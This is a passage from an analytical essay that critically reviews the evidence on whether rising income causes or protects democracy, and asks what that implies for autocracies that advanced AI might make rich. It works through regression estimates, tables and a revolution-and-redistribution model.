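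Przeworski and Limongi write that above $6,055 democracies "could expect to last forever". The data can't establish that. Suppose rich democracies break down at some unknown rate *p* per year. The chance of seeing no breakdowns in 736 years is then (1 − *p*)^736. If *p* were 0.1%, that chance would be 48%, so a perfect record wouldn't be surprising at all. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. Any rate up to 0.4% is therefore compatible with the record at 95% confidence. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of years.)

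At a rate of 0.4% a year, a democracy has roughly a one in three chance of breaking down over a century. This rate is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. But zero breakdowns in 736 country-years doesn't guarantee that democracies will last for centuries.

The same record is strong evidence that rich democracies are safer than poor ones. Democracies with incomes at or below $6,055 broke down 39 times in 875 years, or 4.5% a year. At that rate, the richer democracies would have had about 33 breakdowns.

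Even the limit of 0.4% is probably too low, for two reasons. First, Przeworski and Limongi drew the line exactly at the richest breakdown in their data, which guarantees a count of zero above it. With a round threshold of $6,000, the count is one breakdown in 740 years, and the upper limit rises to 0.64% a year, or nearly an even chance of breakdown over a century. Second, the threshold is based on Argentina, an unusual case that accounts for four of the nine breakdowns above $3,000. Without Argentina, the richest democracy to fall would have been Uruguay in 1973, at $4,034.

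The other reason is that country-years are not independent. The calculation treats the 736 years as if they were, but they come from 32 democracies, observed for an average of 23 years each within the same four decades. Many of these countries were allies of the United States during the Cold War. If that alliance helped keep them democratic, they could all become less safe at once when it weakened. Nobody knows how large the correction should be. If the 736 years carried only as much information as 184 independent ones, a figure chosen for illustration, the limit would be 1.6% a year, or about 80% over a century.

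Statistical models can produce much smaller probabilities because they extend a curve fitted mostly to poorer democracies to incomes at which no democracy has ever failed. Przeworski (2025) applied such a model to the United States, using its income and its 23 past changes of the president's party, and got a probability of 1 in 1.8 million country-years. There are far fewer years of democracy than that to observe, so the number comes mainly from the shape of the curve. When he reported it, he admitted that his results did not equip him to understand what was happening. According to Real Progress' *Democracy Is in Danger, and Not Only in the United States* (2026), he has since said that he was wrong about the United States, although he still considers it a "black swan". It seems more likely that the model underestimated the risk than that something so improbable happened.

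That model also includes a country's experience of handing over power peacefully. This is a problem for the discounting argument, because a rich autocracy that had just become a democracy would have the income but not the experience.

### What this view implies for autocracies

Przeworski and Limongi argue that growing rich does not by itself end an autocracy, but their own numbers don't obviously support this. Autocracies with per capita incomes above $5,000 became democracies at a rate of 5.7% a year, nearly nine times the rate for those under $1,000.

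One of their reasons for discounting this is that nobody could have predicted when a developing autocracy would fall. Nineteen autocracies grew for at least seven years and reached $4,115, the income at which a country was equally likely to be a democracy or an autocracy. Brazil, Czechoslovakia and Portugal became democracies at around that income. Spain passed it in 1964 and stayed autocratic for another 12 years, while Singapore and Malaysia passed it and never democratised. But this is a very demanding test, because development could make democratisation several times more likely in any given year and still leave the date impossible to predict.

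They also warn that small risks add up. Taiwan had an income of $968 in 1961 and had become far richer by the time it held a contested presidential election in the mid-1990s. If its regime had faced a 2% chance of falling each year for reasons unrelated to development, it would have had about an even chance of falling by then. They compare this to a 78-year-old killed by a falling brick, whose death we shouldn't blame on old age. This is a good reason not to conclude too much from a single case, but it doesn't explain the table, because a risk unrelated to income would produce roughly the same yearly rate in every band.

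Their third reason is that autocracies seemed to become more stable again above $6,000. The yearly rate of democratisation falls from 6.4% between $5,001 and $6,000 to 3.3% above $7,000. But the 3.3% comes from a single democratisation in 30 years of observations, which is compatible with any true rate from less than 0.1% to about 17%. We can't tell from this whether very rich autocracies are stable or fragile.

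In their 2000 book, Przeworski and colleagues conclude that development does not generate democracies. But as Boix and Stokes point out, in the book's main regression income affected both democracies and dictatorships, and the book describes the effect as "orders of magnitude larger for democracies". This evidence supports the claim that income matters more for democracy's survival than for its emergence, but not the claim that income has no effect on emergence.

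Przeworski and Limongi also argue that any effect on emergence would hardly matter. With autocracies falling at 5.7% a year and democracies at 0.23%, democracies would eventually make up 96% of rich countries. Even if every rich autocracy fell at once, that could add only four percentage points. (They give these figures for incomes above $4,000, but the rates match their data for incomes above $5,000. For $4,000 the share would be 93%.)

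This argument concerns the long-run outcome, while the discounting argument depends on how long that outcome takes to arrive. The table below keeps the breakdown rate for rich democracies at 0.23% and varies the rate at which autocracies fall.

| Yearly rate at which autocracies fall | Eventual share of democracies | Half-life of an autocracy | Still in place after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (observed above $5,000) | 96% | 12 years | under 1% |
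| 2.1% (average at all incomes) | 90% | 33 years | 12% |
| 0.66% (observed below $1,000) | 74% | 105 years | 52% |

So the discounting argument still has some force if wealth only protects democracy. Autocracies would still sometimes fall by accident, and the democracies that replaced them in rich countries would tend to last. But how long it took to get a lasting democracy would depend on how often those accidents happened. A rich autocracy's wars, economic crises and succession plans would therefore be a better guide to how long it will last than its income.

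### The reply about 1950, and what it leaves unexplained

Of the 20 countries that already had incomes above $4,000 per head when they entered the data, 17 were democracies, which supports Boix and Stokes's complaint that the data start too late.

Other researchers also found an effect of income without using nineteenth-century data. Londregan and Poole (1996), in *Does High Income Promote Democracy?*, found that income helped democratic institutions emerge even after controlling for a country's history, institutions and changes of leader. Epstein, Bates and colleagues, in *Democratic Transitions*, retested the book's conclusion with a third category for partial democracies and found that modernisation theory held up well.

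But the late start can't explain one of Przeworski and Limongi's results. They looked separately at countries that became independent after 1950, which could not have democratised as independent states before the data began. Fifteen autocracies in these countries had incomes above $2,000, and in a combined 185 years only one, Suriname in 1988, became a democracy. In countries that already existed in 1950, autocracies above the same income fell at a rate of 4.3% a year, which would have produced about eight democratisations in 185 years. Londregan and Poole likewise found that income had a stronger effect in Europe than elsewhere. The same income seems to have had a larger effect on democracy in some countries than in others, which suggests that their histories played a part.

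## The view that income and democracy share older causes

If a country's history affects both its income and its politics, rich countries could be mostly democratic even if wealth had no effect on democracy. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared hold this view. It is a bigger problem for the discounting argument than Przeworski and Limongi's view, because it implies that wealth neither creates democracies nor protects them.

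### Income before and after country effects

For *Income and Democracy*, the four economists took readings every five years between 1960 and 2000 in 150 countries and estimated this equation:

*d*ᵢₜ = α · *d*ᵢₜ₋₁ + γ · *y*ᵢₜ₋₁ + δᵢ + μₜ + *u*ᵢₜ

Here *d* is a country's Freedom House score for political rights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *y* is the natural logarithm of its income per head. δ and μ are the country and year fixed effects, and *u* is whatever the other terms don't explain. Because the equation includes the previous score, γ measures how much income moves a country's score away from its level five years earlier.

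Without the country effects, γ was 0.072, so doubling a country's income would add 0.05 to its score after five years. The long-run gain would be 0.17, because about 70% of each score carries over to the next reading. Adding the country effects cut γ to 0.010 and the long-run effect of doubling income to 0.01. Polity scores gave much the same result, with γ falling from 0.053 to −0.006. Schooling had no clear effect either once the country effects were included.

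The table shows estimates of γ from several methods, all using the Freedom House score. The last column shows the range within two standard errors of each estimate.

| Method | Estimate of γ | Standard error | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country effects, 5-year gap | 0.072 | 0.010 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Country effects, 5-year gap | 0.010 | 0.035 | −0.06 to 0.08 |
| Country effects, 10-year gap | 0.053 | 0.066 | −0.08 to 0.19 |
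| Country effects, 20-year gap | −0.030 | 0.156 | −0.34 to 0.28 |
| Country effects, past savings as instrument | −0.020 | 0.081 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Country effects, trading partners' income as instrument | −0.120 | 0.105 | −0.33 to 0.09 |

The four economists describe the relationship as "estimated relatively precisely", but the range for the five-year estimate includes the original 0.072, and the ranges for longer gaps are wider. On Polity scores, which Boix used, the ten-year range runs up to about 0.15, so it includes his ten-year estimate of 0.124. The postwar data therefore leave open whether income matters when we compare each country with itself over time.

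Acemoglu and his co-authors also argue that their estimates are probably too high, if anything, because most things they might have missed, such as a reform that helps both business and voters, would push income and democracy up together. This is reasonable, but errors in the income data usually push an estimate towards zero. The researchers acknowledge that including country effects can make this problem worse, since it removes much of the real variation in income and leaves the errors behind. So we can't treat the estimates as a firm upper limit.

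### Savings, trade and reverse causation

Country effects don't rule out reverse causation, in which democracy makes countries richer, so Acemoglu and his co-authors used two instruments for income. One was how much a country had saved in an earlier five-year period, since countries that save more tend to be richer later. The other, which Boix also used, was the income of a country's trading partners, weighted by how much it traded with each. Both instruments predicted income well, but Acemoglu and his co-authors found no evidence with either that income promotes democracy.

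Both instruments have weaknesses, as the four economists admit. People may save less if they expect a coup, and democratic trading partners may encourage democracy directly. The economists tested the second possibility by adding the partners' democracy scores and found no effect, but their estimate (−0.137, with a standard error of 0.635) is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

Democracy does seem to raise income. Acemoglu and Robinson, with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo, estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% in the long run. That is a big gain, but much too small to explain why rich countries are mostly democracies. In the data for *Income and Democracy*, a typical country in the richer half had 5.6 times the income of a typical country in the poorer half. Even if all the richer countries were democracies and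 all the poorer ones autocracies, a 20% gain would account for only a small part of that gap.

### Events that set countries on different paths

If income doesn't produce democracy and democracy produces only a little income, something else has to explain why they go together. Acemoglu and his co-authors think the cause is what they call critical junctures, periods when events push countries onto paths that are hard to leave. Their examples include the collapse of feudalism, the Reformation, European colonisation and the founding of new states.

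Colonisation is the most detailed example of this view. Where Europeans found large indigenous populations, as in Peru and Bolivia, they set up estates and mines that ran on forced labour. A small elite owned most of the wealth and had a lot to lose from both democracy and economic competition. Where the land was thinly populated and European settlers could survive the local diseases, as in the north-eastern United States, the settlers farmed their own land and demanded secure property and a say in government. These arrangements encouraged investment and made it harder for later elites to seize power. By this account, these early differences explain why the United States became both richer and more democratic than Peru.

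The theory also explains why an association could appear over five centuries and vanish over fifty years. If there are only two readings per country, the method that compares each country with itself gives approximately

estimated γ = true γ + Cov(shocks to democracy, shocks to income) / Var(shocks to income)

where the shocks are changes between the two readings that come from outside the equation. The covariance is large if some event in between, such as colonisation, moved income and democracy together. It should be small if the period contains no such event. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore trust the postwar estimates more than estimates over longer periods.

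They tested the theory on changes in income and democracy between 1500 and 2000. Across 135 countries, the coefficient on income was 0.134. It fell to 0.061 when they controlled for the date of independence and how far institutions constrained the executive just after independence, and to 0.047 when they also controlled for religion, leaving about a third of the association. Among former European colonies, they report that the association disappeared once they also controlled for population density in 1500.

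The measure of early constraints makes this test look stronger than it is. Constraints on the executive are part of the Polity score, which is the outcome the test is meant to explain. The former colonies in the data also became independent in 1918 on average, so for many countries the "early" institutions date from the twentieth century. We would expect a country's institutions in 1965 to predict its institutions in 2000. Population density in 1500 is better evidence for causes that go back centuries, because later democratisation could not have affected it.

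Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, tested whether history could predict the country effects in their regressions, which measure how democratic each country tends to be after allowing for income. Among former colonies, population density in 1500, early constraints on the executive and the date of independence together explained 63% of the variation in these effects. Having been a British colony made no further difference.

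Treisman objects that colonial history and legal origin (whether a country's law descends from English common law, the French civil code or another tradition) explain less than a fifth of the variation in regime type today. This is compatible with the 63% figure, which concerns each former colony's average tendency over four decades rather than which countries are democracies now. Acemoglu and colleagues call their result only suggestive and accept that history leaves much of the variation unexplained, both between countries and over time. But Treisman's figure doesn't show that income itself matters, because history could explain little of the variation and still account for the part that correlates with income.

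### Transitions in both directions

Acemoglu and colleagues also studied transitions directly in their 2007 paper, which appeared in a journal in revised form in 2009. They used one equation for the chance that an autocracy democratises and another for the chance that a democracy survives. They estimated the two together because a country must democratise before its democracy can break down.

In the simplest version, a higher income raised both the chance that an autocracy became democratic and the chance that a democracy stayed democratic. The first result contradicted Przeworski and Limongi's conclusion about autocracies. The economists then controlled for each country's average income, so that the remaining effect came from years in which a country was richer or poorer than usual. With this control, neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

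They illustrate the result for survival with a comparison. Between 1955 and 1990, democracies poorer than the world average were more likely to break down within five years than richer ones. But democracies were no more likely to break down when their income was below their own average, adjusted for world growth, than when it was above it.

This is a problem for the claim that each extra bit of income makes a democracy safer, but less so for the claim that democracies become very safe above some level of income. Switzerland was rich and democratic throughout the period, so comparing its richer and poorer years shows no difference in democracy. If wealth protects Swiss democracy, the protection came from getting rich, which happened before the data begin. Comparisons within countries depend mostly on democracies that broke down, such as Argentina's, and these were rarely rich.

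### Longer periods

Boix and Treisman found that income mattered when they used nineteenth-century data. *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) lists others who found a positive link over longer periods, including Murtin and Wacziarg, Barro, and Gundlach and Paldam, whose data go back to 1850.

Acemoglu and his co-authors also tested a longer period in *Income and Democracy*, following 25 countries at 25-year intervals from 1875 to 2000. The coefficient on income fell from 0.116 to −0.020 when they added country effects, but the second estimate had a standard error of 0.093, so an effect as large as 0.17 is still possible. The sample left out countries without complete records, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain. The income figures were also rough. For example, they used estimates for 1820 as the 1850 figures, and gave Costa Rica,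 Guatemala and Honduras a single shared figure.

Longer data series make a slow effect easier to detect, but on the critical-junctures theory they are also more likely to produce a biased estimate. Acemoglu and his co-authors count nineteenth-century industrialisation as a possible juncture. If they are right, data that begin in 1820 include an event that moved income and democracy together, which biases the estimated effect of income upwards. They concede that income might cause democracy over a much longer horizon than fifty or a hundred years, although they think it unlikely. Adding more decades can't settle this, because both explanations predict a stronger association over longer periods.

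### Scores that can't rise and estimators that disagree

Another reply concerns countries that already have the top democracy score. Their scores can't rise as they grow richer, and a regression that takes the scores literally would treat this as evidence that extra income has no effect. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, discuss work by Jess Benhabib, Alejandro Corvalan and Mark Spiegel, who argued that this could hide an effect of income. The usual correction treats the top score as meaning "at least this democratic". Debowicz and colleagues count Benhabib and his co-authors among the researchers whose results support Lipset.

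The correction deals with a real flaw, but it matters less for the discounting argument than for the debate in general. Autocracies score far below the top of the scale, so the upper limit doesn't stop a rise in their scores from being recorded. Treisman's results for autocracies avoid the problem altogether.

The most technical dispute is about how to estimate the equation. Including both country effects and the previous democracy score biases the results when each country has only a few readings. The econometricians Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond developed one solution, which uses changes between readings to remove everything that stays constant about a country. Older levels of income and democracy then serve as instruments for the changes.

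With this method, Acemoglu and his three co-authors estimated an income coefficient of −0.129 using Freedom House scores and −0.351 using Polity scores. Taken literally, the Polity estimate means that getting richer makes countries considerably less democratic. But the Polity version failed a test of its instruments' validity, and the economists advise caution about it. The method also works poorly if older levels are weak predictors of later changes.

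A related method, system GMM, adds a second set of equations in which past changes help to predict current levels. Debowicz and colleagues cite two studies, by Heid and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, that used it and found a positive effect of income. The method requires the extra assumption that a country's recent growth is unrelated to the permanent features that make it more or less democratic.

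*Income and Democracy* rejects that assumption in a footnote. In its theory, good institutions produce both growth and democracy, so growth must be related to those permanent features. A researcher who accepts the system GMM result therefore has to reject much of the historical explanation before looking at the data, so the result, even if correct, is weak evidence against that explanation.

### Different effects in different countries

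So far, the effect of income has been assumed to be the same everywhere. Cervellati and colleagues let it differ between former colonies and countries that were never colonies. They used the same data as Acemoglu and his co-authors and kept the country effects.

They found that the overall result of zero was an average of opposite effects. In countries that had never been colonies, the five-year coefficient on income was between 0.08 and 0.21, depending on the method. In former colonies it was between −0.06 and −0.14. Income in the never-colonised countries rose on average about 3.4-fold between 1960 and 2000, which corresponds to a short-run gain of 0.10 to 0.26 on the 0-to-1 democracy scale.

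Among the former colonies, the effect of income was clearly negative in those that had no constraints on the executive in 1900, and roughly zero in those that had some. It was also more negative in those that became independent after 1900, and in those that Britain, France or Belgium had ruled. Cervellati and colleagues think development helps democracy where institutions are fairly open, as Lipset expected. Where a narrow elite controls the state, they think hard times may do more for democracy, because people with less to lose are more willing to revolt.

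The result is less secure for never-colonised countries than for colonies. Trading partners' income was a poor instrument in the never-colonised group, so Cervellati and colleagues couldn't use it to rule out reverse causation. Acemoglu and his co-authors had also found a positive effect in 18 Western European countries, but it appeared only with Freedom House scores and disappeared over a longer period. Cervellati and colleagues, however, found the same pattern with Polity scores, and it held when they left out the former socialist countries.

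Zhang (2022), in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge of Latent Group Structure in Panel Data Models*, used a statistical method that infers groups of countries from the data instead of sorting them by colonial history. A researcher can specify which pairs of countries probably belong together, and how confident they are about each pair, but the method can depart from these suggestions if the data don't support them. It sorted ninety countries into five groups, and in some of them income had a positive effect on democracy that Zhang describes as small.

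These results contradict the claim that income never matters, but they also suggest that a country's history affects both its starting point and the effect of income on its democracy. This is worse for the discounting argument than a small positive effect everywhere would be, because today's autocracies are not a random sample of countries. Many of them probably have the kind of history in which, on Cervellati and colleagues' estimates, growth does least for democracy.

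### A fall in democracy before the rise

Debowicz and colleagues propose that the effect of income depends on how rich a country already is. In their model, citizens divide their time between paid work and political activism, while an elite spends money to resist them. When wages rise, citizens give up more pay for each hour they spend on activism. But they are also better off, so they care less about extra goods and relatively more about political rights.

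Which effect is larger depends on how fast people's desire for goods, relative to rights, falls as they consume more. Higher wages draw people away from politics if 1% more consumption reduces this desire by less than 1%, and make them more politically active if the reduction is greater than 1%. The threshold is higher when political rights also bring citizens a larger share of public wealth. Debowicz and colleagues argue that poor countries tend to be in the first situation and rich countries in the second, so democracy should first decline and then recover as income rises.

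This pattern can occur in the model but doesn't have to. If satisfaction from goods is −1/*c*, as in the earlier example of parties fighting over the state, and doesn't depend on political rights, the relative desire for goods falls by about 2% for each 1% of extra consumption, whether people are rich or poor. Higher wages would then always increase activism in the simplest version of the model, with no initial decline.

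To test the theory, Debowicz and colleagues used data from 151 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2010, with Polity scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They estimated one slope for incomes up to $40,000 per head in 2017 dollars and another for incomes above it, using country effects, year effects and the Arellano–Bond method. Each extra $1,000 of income per head was associated with a fall of 0.83 points in the Polity score below $40,000 and a rise of 0.10 points above it.

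So "eventual" in the paper's title refers to a level of income, and the rise beyond that level is slow. On these estimates, an autocracy whose income grows from $10,000 to $40,000 loses about 25 points relative to the worldwide trend. To regain them at 0.095 points per $1,000 (the unrounded figure), it would need an income of about $300,000.

By the same estimates, if a rich autocracy's income rises from $60,000 to $100,000, its score rises by about 4 points over five years. Because 62% of each score carries over, the long-run gain is about 10 points out of 100, or 2 points on Polity's original scale. A country that started at −7 would reach −5, still far below the usual threshold of +6. This is an average, so it might mean that a few rich autocracies democratise completely while most don't change. Either way, the effect is much too small to support the claim that wealth usually ends autocracy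 within decades.

The estimates are fragile, though. Debowicz and colleagues chose $40,000 after comparing how well several turning points fitted the data, which makes the result look more certain than it is. With a turning point of $35,000, neither slope was statistically significant, and with $100,000, the upward slope was no longer significant. When they fitted a smooth curve instead of two straight lines, the turning point moved to about $150,000. When they used V-Dem scores with their preferred method, the result was not significant at $40,000 but was at $50,000 and $70,000.

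Oil is a further complication because several of the richest autocracies depend on it. Debowicz and colleagues still found a decline followed by a rise when they left out major oil producers, but they ran this check only for the smooth curve, and its turning point fell to roughly $63,000. Few countries without much oil had reached that income by 2010. The regressions without major oil producers also failed the test of instrument validity at the usual 5% level.

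Debowicz and colleagues found more encouraging evidence on the mechanism. In the World Values Survey, which covers about 100 countries, interest in politics fell with economic growth in poorer countries and rose with it in richer ones. Attendance at lawful demonstrations followed a similar pattern, though the decline in poorer countries was less certain. They point out that the causation could also run the other way, since people may take more interest in politics because their country has become freer.

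Other researchers have found almost the opposite pattern. Zhang reports that Moral-Benito and Bartolucci found a positive effect of income only in poor countries. Acemoglu and his co-authors looked for effects that change direction as income rises and found none, although Debowicz and colleagues found their pattern in data for the same years. A steep decline below $40,000 is also hard to reconcile with Spain, South Korea and Taiwan, which all democratised below that income after decades of growth. It seems more likely that the result reflects particular countries and decades than that development generally harms democracy this much.

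### The result the discounting argument needs

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and his co-authors could accept that income has a slow effect in some countries, since their data can't rule one out. Treisman found that a few years of growth do little to democratise a country, so he could accept that point. Both could also accept that the gap in democracy between rich and poor countries is an unreliable guide to what would happen if a poor country became rich.

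The discounting argument holds only if an autocracy that becomes much richer also becomes much more likely to democratise within a few decades, even if its history favours autocracy. Neither side has shown this. Treisman's 20-year estimates for autocracies are the closest evidence, but they describe an average autocracy, mostly at incomes far below those that advanced AI might bring.

The argument also depends on the new democracy lasting. A newly rich autocracy that holds its first free election will be protected if wealth itself protects democracies, but not if the protection comes from old institutions like Denmark's.

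Year effects remove changes shared by all countries, so the estimates here that use them rely on countries that grew faster or slower than the rest of the world. If AI made every country richer at about the same time, researchers would have to assume, to apply these estimates, that shared growth affects politics in the same way as growing faster than other countries. None of these regressions tests that assumption.

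## Why development might matter: labour, education, taxation and values

Treisman thinks income itself is probably not the main reason development leads to democracy. As most countries get richer, people also move to cities, take jobs in factories and offices, stay at school longer and become less deferential. Any of these changes might help bring democracy, and oil can make a country rich without most of them.

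### Factory workers and soldiers

Marx compared peasants to potatoes in a sack because they lived side by side but had little to do with each other. Industrialisation brought them together in factories and cities, away from landlords and priests. They could now share grievances, form unions and go on strike, which is a serious threat because employers and governments need their labour.

*Industrialization and Democracy* (van Noort, 2021) provides the best evidence for this channel, using data on manufacturing jobs in 145 countries from 1845 to 2015. The highly developed countries of the West and East Asia all democratised when about a quarter of their workers were in manufacturing. Almost no other country has reached that share without eventually becoming a democracy. The link between manufacturing employment and democracy holds with country and year fixed effects and with controls for income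 and inequality, and it applies to both the start of democracy and its survival.

But "eventually" can mean decades. East Germany and Czechoslovakia were heavily industrial under communist rule for about forty years. Autocrats also often want industry. Using 200 years of data, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen found in *Regimes and Industrialization* (2022) that autocracies industrialise more than democracies do. That can't explain van Noort's result, since it would make a positive link between industry and democracy harder to find, but it does suggest that many autocrats think they can control a factory workforce.

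*Contingent Democrats* (Bellin, 2000) argues that workers and industrialists support democracy only in some circumstances. Unions that owe their privileges to the state have reason to defend the regime, and so do factory owners who rely on state contracts or fear unrest among the poor. Workers who strike often want better pay rather than the vote.

Military service gave ordinary people another source of power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, cite the sociologist Göran Therborn's observation that many democratisations followed wars. Citizens make up a mass army, so they are unusually powerful until the government sends them home, as in Germany after the First World War. Governments that needed recruits from the cities may also have had to offer political rights, because urban workers were better organised than peasants and gave up more pay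 to serve. But rulers can also conscript people without allowing free elections, as Hitler and Stalin did to raise enormous armies.

### Why the rich might extend the vote

A government that promises reform during a war may break that promise once the soldiers have gone home. Acemoglu and Robinson based their theory of democratisation on this problem, which they had also modelled in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001).

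In the model, a rich minority rules and the poorer citizens can revolt. Let δ be the rich minority's share of the population, θ its share of income, and ȳ average income. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys a fraction μ of the economy, and the citizens divide what is left. If the rich share nothing, the citizens gain from a revolution when

(1 − μ)ȳ / (1 − δ) > (1 − θ)ȳ / (1 − δ)

The left side is a citizen's income after a revolution, and the right side is their income without one. The inequality simplifies to θ > μ, so a citizen gains from revolution if the share of income the rich receive (θ) is larger than the share the revolution would destroy (μ).

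In a hypothetical country of 100 people, 20 are rich and total income is 1,600. The rich receive half of it (θ = 0.5), or 40 each, and the other 80 citizens get 10 each. A revolution would destroy 40% of the economy (μ = 0.4), leaving 960 for the citizens to divide. Each would get 12 instead of 10, so they would gain from revolution.

The rich could offer to tax all incomes at the same rate and divide the revenue equally among everyone. Taxes cause some waste, which in this example is 2τ³/9 of average income at a tax rate of τ. The best rate for the citizens is then 75%, which would leave each of them with 13 and make them better off than revolution would. But the citizens know that the rich may cancel the tax once the danger has passed. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the rich will keep their word.

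| Outcome | Each citizen gets | Each rich person gets |
|---|---|---|
| No redistribution, no revolution | 10 | 40 |
| Revolution | 12 | 0 |
| Promise of a 75% tax, kept half the time | 11.50 on average | 30.25 on average |
| Democracy, in which citizens set the 75% tax | 13 | 20.50 |

The promise is worth less to the citizens than revolution, so it won't stop them from revolting. They would accept it only if the rich were at least two-thirds likely to keep it. Extending the vote solves the problem because the citizens can then set the tax themselves after the danger has passed. The rich lose almost half their income but avoid losing everything. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) uses the same commitment problem to explain why harmful economic institutions persist, in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson.

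The condition θ > μ does not depend on the level of income, so if everyone in the example became ten times richer, the citizens and the rich would make the same choices. In this model, growth helps democracy only if it changes something else, such as the damage a revolution would do or the cost of putting one down.

The rich can also use force. In the example, they would choose repression over democracy if repression cost them less than about 49% of their income. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast China in 1989, where the Communist Party crushed the Tiananmen Square protests with tanks, with Romania that year, where the army sided with the demonstrators. More inequality makes revolution more attractive to citizens, but it also makes democracy more expensive for the rich and repression more tempting. The model therefore predicts democracy when inequality is moderate.

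### When the threat of revolt disappears

Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, describes a version of the model that repeats every year. In most years the citizens can't organise. The model represents this by setting μ to 1, which means a revolution would leave nothing to divide. The rich then set taxes to zero. Each year there is a probability *q* of a crisis, which makes revolution possible again.

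Citizens could threaten to revolt at the next crisis if the rich broke a promise. Suppose people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. In the example above, if crises come every ten years on average, this threat lets the rich credibly promise enough to stay in power. If crises come once a century, the threat is too weak, because the rich could expect decades of untaxed income after breaking the promise. They would then have to extend the vote at the first crisis, unless they could put the revolt down. With a 1% chance of a crisis each year, the half-life of the autocracy would be 69 years.

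If *q* is zero, citizens never gain from revolution, so the rich never need to promise them anything, let alone extend the vote. The autocracy never ends, and each citizen keeps receiving 10 a year. Even if growth raised that amount to 100, it would not give the rich any reason to share power.

Repression that always works has nearly the same effect. In the repeated version, the rich pay for it only in crisis years, while democracy costs each of them 19.5 every year. If crises came once a century, the rich would rather spend a whole year's income on repression than accept democracy. The model produces democracy in such a country only if force is unreliable, which depends on whether soldiers and police obey.

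Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, accept that elites would have no special incentive to redistribute if the risk of revolution fell to zero. They doubt this will happen, because new technology may give citizens powerful weapons as well as better surveillance to governments.

The historical evidence for the model is mixed. Acemoglu notes that most democratisations in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America happened amid social unrest. He also describes work by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who tested whether revolutionary threats led European governments to extend the vote, using events in neighbouring countries as an instrument. But a nearby revolution can spread democratic ideas as well as frighten rulers, and the two effects are hard to separate. Treisman finds that deliberate power-sharing fits at most about a third of democratisations, which also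 limits how many cases the model can explain.

### Wealth that rulers can't easily take

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, whose work Treisman reviews, proposed a different reason for rulers to share power. A ruler can tax a landowner heavily because land can't move. Factories are harder to tax this way, and skills, ideas and money in foreign banks are harder still. If moving a business abroad costs its owner 10% of its value, a ruler who takes much more than that and offers nothing in return will probably lose the business. To raise more, the ruler may have to give taxpayers some control over how the government spends the money.

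Boix similarly argued that a wealthy ruling class has less reason to fear a poor majority if voters can't easily seize its wealth. As an economy moves from farming towards finance and knowledge, wealth becomes harder to seize, so asset owners gain bargaining power against an autocrat and have less to fear from elections.

This is a plausible account of how parliaments of property owners arose. It explains universal suffrage less well, because a ruler who needs money from a few thousand investors can bargain with them alone. The ruler could also offer them low taxes and reliable courts instead of a vote.

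Lipset suggested that the rich would accept democracy once a country had so much wealth that some redistribution hardly mattered to them. Treisman objects that a poor majority could redistribute much more, even everything the rich own, and a loss that large would matter to them.

A more basic objection is that democracy has often failed to increase redistribution. Treisman cites Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who studied income and inheritance taxes in the West and concluded that democracy alone did not raise taxes on the rich. He also cites Michael Albertus, who found that autocracies have seized and reallocated land more often than democracies. Acemoglu reports from his research with Robinson and others that democracies collect more tax but have little or no effect on inequality. This may be because, for instance, the middle class captures the benefits or old elites keep their influence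 after losing formal power.

If democracy redistributes little, citizens in the revolution model gain little from the vote and the rich have little to fear from it. The model may still hold for 1848 or 1918 if people at the time expected redistribution. This defence is less convincing for later transitions, when elites could see that the rich had remained rich in existing democracies. Treisman adds that if democracy protects property better than autocracy does, the rich should want democracy most when their wealth is in land and easy to seize, which is the opposite of what Boix predicts.

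### Schooling

Students learn to read, argue and organise at school, and may become more confident about taking part in politics. A literate public also creates a market for newspapers, and universities bring together students, who often lead protests. Development increases the demand for schooling because employers need skilled workers. In Britain, enrolment among ten-year-olds rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, after industrialists had lobbied for public schools.

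In *The democratic transition* (2014), Murtin and Wacziarg used data from 1870 to 2000 and found that primary schooling strongly predicted democracy, while income predicted it less strongly. They found little evidence that democracy raised schooling or income. Treisman reports their estimate that the spread of primary education accounts for half of the worldwide increase in democracy over the period.

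Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *From Education to Democracy* (2005), which used more recent data. They found no link between changes in schooling and changes in democracy between 1970 and 1995. As with income, the link appears over the longer period but not the shorter one.

Timing is another difficulty. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan 2020) found that state-controlled primary schooling emerged about a century before democratisation. In three quarters of the countries that democratised, most people already had access to primary school. This supports Murtin and Wacziarg on the direction of causation, since democracy can't have created schools that already existed. But if schooling leads to democracy, it may take generations, which is a problem for an argument that relies on autocracies ending within decades. The timing also shows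 that many autocrats were willing to educate their people, perhaps because they expected to decide what the schools taught.

A Chinese reform offers an unusually good test of whether they can do so. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new high-school politics textbooks, province by province, with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. Students in the same province who started high school a year apart could have entirely different textbooks. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who had used the old and new books, after removing fixed differences between provinces and between year groups.

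The new textbooks made students trust government officials more and see China as more democratic. Students also became more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and of free markets. Most of these attitudes moved by 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the median to roughly the 54th to 58th percentile. Trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change, which suggests that the books taught students to trust officials in particular. The government had also wanted to increase support for environmental protection, but that support fell slightly, if anything. The textbooks had no clear effect on political behaviour.

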